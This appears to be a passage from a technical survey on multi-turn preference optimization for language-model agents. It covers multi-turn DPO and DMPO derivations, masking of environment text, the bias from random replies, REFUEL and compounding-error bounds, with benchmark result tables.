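Of these methods, only Agentic-DPO samples from the policy being trained and stops after one step. Direct Diversity Optimization does not run that policy while collecting branches. Neither procedure tests whether the policy can follow up on a good action or recover from a bad one. Both also leave out the states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes, and Chen and Yuille give this omission as the main difference between their method and online reinforcement learning. Their benchmark results come from complete runs, so the gap is in the training data rather than the evaluation. REFUEL, covered under training contexts, has the current policy generate both the shared prefix and the two continuations.

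### Choosing what to compare

A reasonable rule is to use the shortest comparison that contains everything the verdict depends on. Comparing single turns is enough when a competent judge could decide from the transcript and the two replies, as with factual errors, tone and malformed tool calls. If the verdict depends on how the user or the environment responds, the comparison should be between branches, with the current policy writing the continuations and the results averaged over several runs of each branch. Whole conversations suit qualities spread over many turns, such as good teaching, and settings where nobody can restart a conversation from the middle.

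Researchers can run a small trial to check whether turn labels are good enough. They take a sample of pairs that judges have labelled by turn, use the current policy to continue the conversation from each reply to the end several times, and count how often the outcomes contradict the labels. Repeating the trial after a large policy update also shows which labels have gone out of date.

If the comparisons are too short, the policy wins more single-turn comparisons without completing more tasks, or it starts guessing instead of asking questions. If branch labels reverse when the same policy runs the same pair again, they were based on too few rollouts. If they reverse only under a newer policy, they are stale.

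With whole trajectories, one warning sign is that results vary widely between training runs. In Chen and Yuille's τ-bench experiment, whole-trajectory training of the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 20.9% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Another warning sign is a falling probability for the winning actions, which may mean that training is punishing good turns. Tang found this probability more informative than accuracy on the training pairs. Of the three configurations that the paper reports in detail, the one that separated winners from losers most widely made the winning actions less probable than they were under the reference policy, and the model lost skills it had before.

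A dataset can also lack a comparison at the point where the policy fails. In the telecom domain of Tang's benchmark, about half of the runs used up their 50 steps looking up one phone line after another and never attempted a repair. Divergence-point pairs gave no direct signal for these runs, and telecom performance hardly changed. Tang suggests using demonstrations of when to stop gathering information and act.

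## Choosing a loss for multi-turn preference data

A preference label on a whole conversation doesn't show which of the model's turns led to it, so the loss has to spread the label over all of them. Single-turn DPO can't do this because its normalizing terms cancel only when both outputs continue the same context. Two papers remove these terms in different ways. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) shows that they cancel within each conversation if the replies the model receives are predictable. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2024) changes the KL penalty so that only one such term exists. Most later work on agents has moved to reinforcement learning on outcomes, but preference losses remain in use where new rollouts take a lot of resources.

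### Deriving DPO for several turns

Xiong and colleagues trained models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the interpreter's output and continuing from there. Preferences are between two whole trajectories that start from the same problem. Each trajectory $\tau$ has a utility $u(\tau)$, and the Bradley-Terry model turns differences in utility into preferences. The policy maximizes expected utility minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy at every turn. (The paper writes $\eta$ for $\beta$.)

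The solution works backwards from the last turn. Once the transcript up to that turn is fixed, only one action remains, so this is the single-turn problem again. The optimal policy reweights the reference by $e^{u/\beta}$, and the value it achieves, after the penalty, is $\beta \log Z$. One turn earlier, each action leads to a reply and then to a state whose value is already known. The average of that value over the possible replies takes the place of the utility. Repeating the step back to the first prompt gives

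$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} u(\tau) & \text{if } t = T-1, \\ \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] & \text{if } t < T-1, \end{cases}$$

$$V(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q(s_t,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s_t) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{(Q(s_t,a) - V(s_t))/\beta}.$$

Unlike the Q-values used so far, these assume the optimal policy from the next turn on and subtract its KL penalties. Taking the logarithm of the last formula gives $Q(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_t)$ for every turn. Adding up these equations and rearranging gives the utility of the whole trajectory:

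$$u(\tau) = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}}_{(A)} + \underbrace{V(s_0)}_{(B)} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] \Big)}_{(C)}.$$

Term A is the sum of the scaled log-ratios over the model's own turns. Term B is the value of the first prompt, which both trajectories share, so it cancels when one utility is subtracted from the other. Term C measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the model's prospects are after each reply than expected before the reply arrived.

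A code interpreter normally returns the same output whenever it runs the same code from the same state. Only one next state is then possible, its value equals its own expectation, and C is zero. The difference in utility depends only on the log-ratios, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right)\right],$$

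where $w$ marks the winning trajectory and $l$ the losing one. The formula printed in the paper has the two sums the other way round, and minimizing it as printed would make losing trajectories more probable. Some intermediate lines also omit the factor $\eta$. The winner comes first in the original loss of Rafailov and colleagues and in the gradient that Xiong and colleagues print later, so the reversal looks like a misprint rather than a mistake in the method.

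Putting the probability of each whole trajectory into single-turn DPO gives the same loss more quickly. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. But term C does not appear in this derivation, so it does not show that the loss is wrong when replies are random.

For random replies, Xiong and colleagues give a bound. With probability at least 0.9,

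$$|C| \le 4 \Big( \sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \sigma_t^2 \Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of $V(s_{t+1})$ given the current state and action. The bound depends on how much the replies change the model's prospects, and varied wording alone doesn't matter. A passenger could confirm a travel date in a hundred different ways without adding anything to C, whereas a yes or no to "Did you travel?" can decide the whole claim.

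Tools can also make a trajectory's outcome depend on luck. A search request may time out, or a server may return an error unrelated to the query. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains a search agent by reinforcement learning, removes trajectories that failed for such reasons before computing any update, so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid actions that failed only by chance.

### Masking text the model did not write

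The sums in the loss cover only the model's own turns. A transcript also contains the interpreter's output or the user's messages, and a careless implementation treats all of it as one long response. To prevent this, Xiong and colleagues set the training label of every outside token to −100, which makes the software leave the token out of the loss.

Without this mask, training can widen the gap between winner and loser by making the model better at predicting interpreter output in winning trajectories and worse at it in losing ones. Neither change helps the model write correct code. Long outputs also contribute more tokens to the sum. Xiong and colleagues describe badly written code that produced long, abnormal messages, and they argue that learning to predict such text harms the model's reasoning.

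The experiments tested the loss on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set that covers several mathematical fields. Each model first learned from worked solutions that use Python, then went through three rounds of preference training on a total of 60,000 problems. Each round sampled 30 trajectories per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one, with at most six turns each. Each preference pair contained a random trajectory that reached the right answer and a random one that did not. Right answers that came straight after an error message the model had ignored were discarded, because the model had probably memorized them.

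| Model | Before preference training | Outside text included | Outside text masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Each cell shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and then on MATH. Masking raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points in every case. Training made the models more reliable but didn't expand the range of problems they could solve. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once was about the same before and after training.

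Masking is also used in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), which trains agents to operate everyday apps, computes the loss only on tokens the model produced.

### When luck decides the comparison

Xiong and colleagues state that their loss is biased when a person or another language model writes the replies. For example, suppose the railway assistant can file a difficult claim in two ways. The standard scheme (action A) always yields a utility of 6. A more generous scheme (action B) yields 8 if the company accepts the claim, which happens 60% of the time, and −3 if it refuses. B yields $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times (-3) = 3.6$ on average, so A is better by 2.4. The company's decision is the random reply. For B, term C is +4.4 after an acceptance and −6.6 after a refusal.

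A judge now compares finished conversations, following the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and $\beta$ is 1. The share of comparisons that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.6\,\sigma(6-8) + 0.4\,\sigma(6+3) \approx 0.6 \times 0.12 + 0.4 \times 1.00 \approx 0.47.$$

The loss leaves out C, so it fits the two log-ratios to this 47%, and collecting more labels would only make that estimate more precise. If the reference policy chooses each action half the time, training lowers the probability of A from 50% to 47%, although the optimal policy would choose A 92% of the time. Average utility falls from 4.80 to 4.73.

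The sigmoid causes the error because it flattens large differences. When the company refuses the claim, A leads by 9, but this adds barely more to A's share of wins than a lead of 4 would. B's smaller, more frequent wins therefore outweigh its rare large losses.

The bias is milder when an episode can only succeed or fail. For two actions at a single decision, the expected label always favours the action that succeeds more often, and at worst the loss understates the gap between them. Their order can reverse only when there are more than two levels of utility, as in the clarifying-question example, where the extra turn carried a small penalty.

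*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found a similar problem with simulated preferences in small grid worlds, where entering a risky cell gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. It compared a model in which people choose between stretches of behaviour by summed reward with one in which they choose by regret, meaning how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. With 3,000 labelled pairs per world, learning under the regret model always led to near-optimal behaviour, and learning under the summed-reward model did not. Labels for the railway assistant could therefore come from a judge who knows the odds and assesses the decision to gamble regardless of the outcome, although ordinary raters rarely know the odds.

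If numerical scores are available, a regression avoids the bias. Instead of predicting who wins, it fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in utility:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(A) - \ell_\theta(B)] - (u_A - u_B)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is again the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference. In the example, $u_A - u_B$ is −2 in 60% of pairs and +9 in the other 40%. A squared error is smallest at the average, which is 2.4, the correct difference. REFUEL, covered in the section on training contexts, uses a regression of this kind. It should include only the log-ratios of the turn being compared. If the sum also runs over later turns, the policy's probabilities at those turns can partly fit the luck.

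If only a judge's verdicts are available, the judge can compare averages over several continuations of each action. A wins 67% of comparisons with two continuations of B and 78% with five. As the number of continuations grows, A's win rate approaches the 92% that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a difference of 2.4. A few continuations are enough to get the order right, but the loss still underestimates how much better A is.

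Xiong and colleagues propose a third remedy but leave it to future work. A second network would learn the values $V$ and estimate $C$ for each trajectory, and the loss would include that estimate as a margin. In the railway example, a log-ratio difference of 2.4 would then correctly predict the judge's choices both when the company accepts and when it refuses. But training a value network removes much of DPO's simplicity, and they acknowledge that it makes the line between preference losses and conventional reinforcement learning less clear.

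### DMPO and the weight of early turns

Shi and colleagues' loss, direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), penalizes a different kind of drift. The usual KL penalty compares what two policies do at each turn. DMPO compares their state-action occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy is in a given state and takes a given action there:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{p_\pi(s_0{=}s,\, a_0{=}a) + \gamma\, p_\pi(s_1{=}s,\, a_1{=}a) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\, p_\pi(s_{T-1}{=}s,\, a_{T-1}{=}a)}{1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}},$$

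where the discount $\gamma$ makes later turns count for less. The idea comes from imitation learning. In a state that the expert never visited, matching the expert's choices gives no guidance. Matching the expert's occupancy still favours actions that lead back to familiar states.

If $d$ could be any distribution, the best one would be $d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$, where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for a single turn. This is one distribution over all state-action pairs, so it has a single $Z$ instead of one for each context. Adding up a trajectory's discounted rewards multiplies $\log Z$ by $1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}$, which is larger for longer trajectories. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's total by this sum, so that $\log Z$ appears once on each side of the comparison and cancels. They present this as a theoretical reason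 for length normalization, which other researchers had found useful in practice.

The last step replaces the occupancy ratios, which nobody can observe directly. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, and the ratio at turn $t$ becomes the product of the policy ratios at all turns up to and including $t$. Early actions therefore enter many terms and late actions only a few. Collecting the terms gives the multi-turn DPO loss with each log-ratio multiplied by a weight,

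$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five turns, DMPO's weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn counts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights fall in equal steps from 1 to 0.2, so no value of $\gamma$ makes DMPO equal to the loss that Xiong and colleagues derived.

The derivation assumes that a policy can produce any occupancy measure, and Shi and colleagues concede that this may not hold. Each new state consists of the old transcript, the model's action and the reply, so a policy can't reach a transcript more often than it reaches the beginning of that transcript. It also can't change the odds of a reply. In the railway example, the ideal occupancy measure would make acceptances far more common than refusals, but the company accepts 60% of claims regardless of the assistant's policy. Shi and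 colleagues regard DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases. But it doesn't correct for luck. With one decision per conversation, DMPO gives that decision a weight of 1 and learns the same wrong preference for B.

The experiments used WebShop, the science tasks of ScienceWorld and the household tasks of ALFWorld. Expert trajectories were the winners, and a model trained to imitate them generated the losers. In the "noisy" setting, the losers included trajectories with repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives average rewards in that setting. "Unseen" tasks are unlike those in training.

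| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. The largest difference in the table was on familiar ALFWorld tasks, where DMPO scored 0.041 lower. In the "clean" setting, which excludes the degenerate losing trajectories, the team tested Llama-2-7B on two of the benchmarks. On WebShop, DMPO scored 0.701 and ETO, which applies DPO to whole trajectories, scored 0.698. On ScienceWorld, DMPO led ETO by 0.724 to 0.685 on familiar tasks and by 0.617 to 0.611 on unfamiliar ones.

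The best discount factor was small when the losing trajectories were noisy and larger when they were clean. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the losing trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's stayed steady. Both results suggest that much of DMPO's benefit comes from giving less weight to late turns, where a failing agent tends to repeat itself. A team with clean pairs of similar length has less to gain from DMPO.

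### Keeping the policy stable

All these losses depend on the gap between winner and loser, and training can widen the gap while both become less probable. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested how easily this breaks a model whose output must follow a strict format. With a weak KL penalty, models trained with DPO on stored pairs often stopped following the format, since the loss controls only the two outputs in each pair. With GRPO, which scores new samples from the current model, all outputs followed the format even without a penalty. Very strong penalties also made it harder for the model to follow the format.

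*Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies* compares losses in a grid world and a shared-control racing task. DPO and a related method, contrastive preference optimization, could make the policy worse when the data lacked valid losing examples. They also had trouble recovering different good behaviours from the initial model. Adding an imitation term to GRPO made it more robust in some of the settings.

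The evidence on adding an imitation term to DPO is mixed. In Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO, removing the term cut the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench from 90.9% to 72.5%. In a separate test that left out the initial round of imitation, accuracy was zero because the model's tool calls no longer followed a readable format. Xiong and colleagues found that adding the term hurt a well-prepared model, lowering Gemma-1.1-it-7B from 83.9% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH. The same term helped a version of the model with only 100 steps of initial fine-tuning, raising its scores after one round by 3.2 and 2.2 points, respectively.

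The difference may come from how likely the model already is to produce the winning actions. In Agentic-DPO the winners come from an expert, so the model may give them low probability. Xiong and colleagues drew their winners from the model's own samples. The imitation term made those winning trajectories more probable, but they think it also narrowed the range of solutions, leaving less variety for the next round of pairs. Tang found that a falling probability for winning actions was a useful warning sign, but Xiong and colleagues' result shows that a rising probability doesn't guarantee a better model.

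The learning rate and the reference policy also matter. Xiong and colleagues saw the model's reasoning collapse within a few steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while rates of 2 to $4 \times 10^{-7}$ worked. They also replaced the reference with the latest model after every round, which removes the limit on total drift. Keeping the original reference reduced the final scores to 79.9% and 48.0%, below the run that included the interpreter's text. They suspect that replacing the reference helped because checking a mathematical answer gives a more accurate reward than judging a chat, so replacing it may be less safe with a learned reward model.

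### Preference losses and outcome rewards

Reinforcement learning on outcome rewards scores each trajectory at the end, such as 1 if the agent's code passes its tests, and trains on new rollouts. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper on long agent tasks, reports that this is now the dominant way to post-train agents and that GRPO is the most common choice.

Direct comparisons don't show that one approach is always best. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several methods on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests in simulated everyday apps. The table gives the share of tasks completed in the normal test set.

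| Method | Type | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DMPO | Preference loss | 59.0% |
| DPO on pairs from a tree search | Preference loss | 57.0% |
| GRPO | Outcome rewards | 58.0% |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a value network | Outcome rewards | 50.8% |
| LOOP, the paper's own method | Outcome rewards | 71.3% |

LOOP combines PPO with a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each rollout with the average of the others on the same task. It beat DMPO by 12 points, but GRPO did not beat DMPO, and the three reinforcement learning methods differed by more than 20 points. A result for one such method is therefore weak evidence about outcome rewards in general.

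In Chen and Yuille's experiments, how ETO compares with GRPO depends on the task. The table gives the percentage of correct or completed tasks for each method at three sizes of Qwen3.5.

| Benchmark and method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, ETO | 85.3 | 88.5 | 92.5 |
| StableToolBench, GRPO | 85.0 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| τ-bench retail, ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
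| τ-bench retail, GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |

GRPO did better in the long conversations of τ-bench but fell behind on StableToolBench. Chen and Yuille explain that the four rollouts in a group were often all correct or all wrong, which made every advantage zero, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

Outcome rewards keep the size of each result, which a win-or-lose label discards. GRPO loses part of this information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. In the railway example, a group with one A and one B always yields advantages of +1 and −1, and B gets the +1 in 60% of such groups, so the average advantage favours B. With four of each, it favours A again. *Search More, Think Less* trains its search agent with REINFORCE leave-one-out, a simpler algorithm with the same kind of baseline as LOOP, because its advantage estimates are unbiased.

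An outcome reward also doesn't show which turn deserves the credit. GRPO usually gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) instead rewards each turn separately, using feedback from the tool, and reports clear gains over GRPO with the same data. Such extra rewards can outweigh the outcome reward. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trained computer-use agents on eight rollouts per task, with +1 for success, −1 for failure and a bonus of 0.1 for each new successful tool call. After normalization, the outcome contributed only about 0.07 at a typical step, so the bonus was the stronger signal wherever it applied.

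Outcome rewards require an environment that can run thousands of episodes and check the result, which is possible for apps, search and computer use but not for conversations with real people. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) therefore uses only stored data. In its benchmark, ColBench, an agent writes a Python function with a collaborator who knows the details but reveals them only when asked. The collaborator is played by a language model with access to the reference code. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed all the hidden tests in 22.4% of tasks before training, 28.2% after imitating successful conversations, and 34.4% after multi-turn DPO. The DPO loss is biased here in theory because the collaborator's replies are random, but it still helped considerably. This may be partly because the reward is pass-or-fail, which limits how misleading luck can be.

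SWEET-RL reached 40.4%. It first trains a critic with access to the reference code on pairs of whole conversations, so that the critic can score individual turns. For each turn in the stored data, the policy then generates 16 candidates, the critic ranks them, and ordinary DPO trains the policy to prefer a candidate from the top half over one from the bottom half. This step needs no new conversations. When the critic had no access to the reference code, the result fell to 31.2%, below plain multi-turn DPO, so the method depends on information that many real conversations lack. The critic also needs enough data, as multi-turn DPO did better when there were only 3,000 stored conversations.

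A masked preference loss is a sensible starting point for a team with stored conversations and no hidden reference answer, particularly if outcomes are simply success or failure. If rerunning the environment takes few resources and the result is easy to check, outcome rewards have the added advantage of training the policy on the states its own actions lead to.

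## Training on the contexts the policy produces

Training a policy on its own contexts requires running new episodes, which takes a lot of resources. A team can first measure how much worse its policy does in contexts it helped create.

### The prefix-swap test

The prefix-swap test scores the same policy in two sets of contexts. First, the team gives the policy a stored transcript up to turn $t$, lets it continue and scores the continuation. Then the team runs the policy from the same opening prompt, with a user or an environment replying, and uses the same scoring method from turn $t$ on. The gap between the two average scores estimates the harm from context shift at that turn. At turn one the contexts are identical, so a gap there points to a fault in the setup.

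Suppose the railway assistant resolves 80% of claims when it takes over a stored conversation at turn two, and 78% when it takes over at turn eight. When it wrote the earlier assistant turns itself, it resolves 79% and 61%, so the gap between the two conditions grows from 1 point at turn two to 17 points at turn eight.

Some of those 17 points may reflect harder situations. By turn eight the assistant may have filed the wrong form, and any policy would struggle from there. To estimate how much this matters, the team can have a stronger model continue from both sets of prefixes. If the stronger model's success rate falls from 85% to 76%, about 9 points come from the situations themselves and about 8 from the way the assistant handles them. The split is rough, since the stronger model may also be better at repairing damage.

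With 500 conversations per version and success rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points. Conversations that finish early also distort the result, because the ones still running at turn eight are mostly the harder ones. Comparing only prompts for which both versions reach that turn helps. If a simulated user supplies the replies, its errors also affect the gap.

### How models handle their own earlier output

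*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment of this kind with a deliberately simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to five-letter words. On each turn it is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

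Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so old errors did not count twice. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its initial level, which shows the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. They suggest that models learn to predict likely text, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake likely. Past errors did not have this effect on models that reason before they answer.

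Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six tasks, such as writing code and database queries. A simulated user revealed each instruction piece by piece. Every model did worse than when it received the whole instruction at once, even in conversations of two turns. The size of the drop is unclear, since the abstract gives an average of 39% and the introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%. The models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. These results are weaker evidence about context shift than the running totals, because the models also received the information later. A control that put all the pieces into one message only tests whether the rewording caused the drop.

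Contexts also drift when a model has learned to copy an expert. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran two student models and their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on ten software problems. They converted the transcript at each turn into a numerical vector and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and rose more slowly after that. Separate samples of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout. The distances don't measure how much harm the drift does.

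None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. The result for reasoning models suggests that newer systems may be less prone to repeating their own errors, at least in arithmetic. But reasoning can't withdraw a form the railway assistant has already submitted, so even a model that ignores its past mistakes can end up in worse situations than those in its training data.

### How errors compound

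A standard argument, dating to 2010 work by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, bounds the possible damage. Suppose an expert produced the training contexts, and in those contexts the trained policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability at most $e$ per turn. There are $H$ turns, each with a reward between 0 and 1.

Imagine running both policies side by side, so that they choose the same action as often as possible and then get the same reply. Until they first disagree, their contexts are identical. By the start of turn $t$, the chance that they have disagreed is at most $(t-1)e$, the sum of the earlier deviations. Adding the chance of a disagreement at turn $t$ itself gives $te$. After a disagreement the training data say nothing about what the policy will do, so the bound assumes that it loses the whole reward of every remaining turn. The total loss is therefore at most

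$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} t\,e \;=\; e\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $\pi_E$ is the expert. With $e = 0.02$, the bound is 1.1 out of a possible 10 for ten turns, and 25.5 out of 50 for fifty turns.

This is a worst case, in which an assistant misreads one date and never does anything useful again. If the policy instead recovers after each error, losing about two turns' worth of reward, the expected loss is roughly $2eH$, or 0.4 over ten turns and 2 over fifty. But as with the mathematics tutor, records of flawless work contain no examples of recovery.

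In preference learning, the deviation $e$ includes intended change as well as error. Training is meant to make the policy act differently from the one that produced the logs, so even a successful update shifts the contexts. The sum of earlier deviations still bounds this shift, but the bound is very loose when the improvement is large.

Foster, Block and Misra argued in 2024 that imitation can avoid the growth with length if training minimizes log loss, the usual loss for language models. The argument starts from the divergence between whole trajectories, which, as with the KL penalty, is a sum over turns:

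$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\pi_E}\,\|\,p_\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\pi_E}}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The average covers only the expert's contexts, so stored expert data are enough to reduce it. If the reward for the whole conversation lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss to $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$. With $\Delta = 0.02$, the loss is at most 0.1, regardless of the number of turns.

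The result requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range as conversations get longer, that training can reach a policy that matches the expert, and that learning this policy not get harder with length, as when one rule applies at every turn. If instead each turn adds 0.02 to $\Delta$, the sum reaches 1 after 50 turns and the bound loosens to 0.71. A small student may be unable to match a much larger expert. The result is also about copying an expert, so it doesn't cover a policy that preference training has deliberately moved away from its logs.

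### REFUEL

REFUEL, introduced by Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, trains on preference-style pairs while letting the current policy write the whole context. Each round repeats the following steps for many opening prompts:

1. Choose a conversation length and, at random, one turn $h$ within it.
2. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ with a simulated user to the end of the conversation.
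3. Return to turn $h$, sample a second response from the same context and play that branch to the end too.
4. Score both finished conversations with a reward model, giving $R$ and $R'$.

Training then minimizes a squared error for the two responses $a$ and $a'$ at turn $h$:

$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s_h)}{\pi_k(a \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s_h)}{\pi_k(a' \mid s_h)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2.$$

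The loss is derived as in DPO, with Q-values in place of rewards and $\pi_k$ as the reference policy. The normalizer cancels because both responses continue the same context, so the difference in log-ratios should equal the difference in Q-values divided by $\beta$ (the paper writes $1/\eta$ for $\beta$). The Q-values are not observed, but $R - R'$ equals their difference on average, so with a squared error, random replies add noise but no bias.

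Suppose that at turn three the railway assistant is equally likely to ask about the ticket or file the claim at once. In one pair of branches asking scores 0.5 higher, and in another it scores 0.1 lower, so on average it scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratio difference should be 0.4, which raises the probability of asking from 50% to about 60%. The next round starts from this new policy, so more of its conversations include the passenger's answer to the question.

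REFUEL's guarantee compares it with any other policy $\pi^*$ that its training data cover. After $K$ rounds, at least one of the policies produced so far satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k) \;\le\; O\!\left(H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}} + H\sqrt{C_s\,C_a\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the regression. The coefficient $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ reaches a context and how often a training policy reaches it, and $C_a$ is the same kind of ratio for responses. Both must be finite. If the best strategy depends on asking about connecting trains and the current policy never asks, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply. Even finite ratios can make it weak. With five turns, $C_s C_a = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the second term is 0.5 before constants, half the range of a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes a uniformly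 random starting policy, whereas the experiments started from a trained language model.

#### Own prefixes and training at every turn

Unlike ordinary single-turn training, REFUEL uses the policy's own prefixes and trains on every turn instead of only the last. Gao and colleagues tested each change separately with REBEL, the single-turn regression loss that REFUEL extends. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model simulated the user in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the 8-billion-parameter model before this training. The table gives win rates in percent, and the average covers all five turns.

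| Training data | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged prefixes and logged responses, last turn only | 51.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Logged prefixes, new responses, last turn only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Logged prefixes, new responses, every turn | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Own prefixes, last turn only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, round 1: own prefixes, every turn | 54.6 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
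| REFUEL, round 2 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Switching from logged prefixes to the model's own raises the average win rate by 2.7 points when training covers only the last turn and by 2.1 when it covers every turn. Training on every turn instead of only the last adds 2.7 points with logged prefixes and 2.1 with the model's own. With 500 test conversations, each win rate has a sampling error of about 4 points, and averaging the five turns removes only part of this noise because they come from the same conversations. None of these four gains is clearly distinguishable from noise. REFUEL's lead of almost 10 points over training on logged responses is clear, and its lead of about 5 points over training on new responses to logged prefixes is borderline.

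With training on the last turn only, the run with the model's own prefixes did 9.4 points better at turn five than the run with logged prefixes. The difference is clear and appears where context shift should matter most. But the runs also differed in conversation length: 20% of conversations had five turns in the run with the model's own prefixes, compared with only 3.2% in the run with logged prefixes. More practice with long conversations could explain part of the gain. The difference in lengths could also explain why the runs with logged prefixes and new responses did better at turn one, since more than half of their conversations had a single turn. Resampling the logged prefixes to match the lengths in the other run would have made the comparison fairer.

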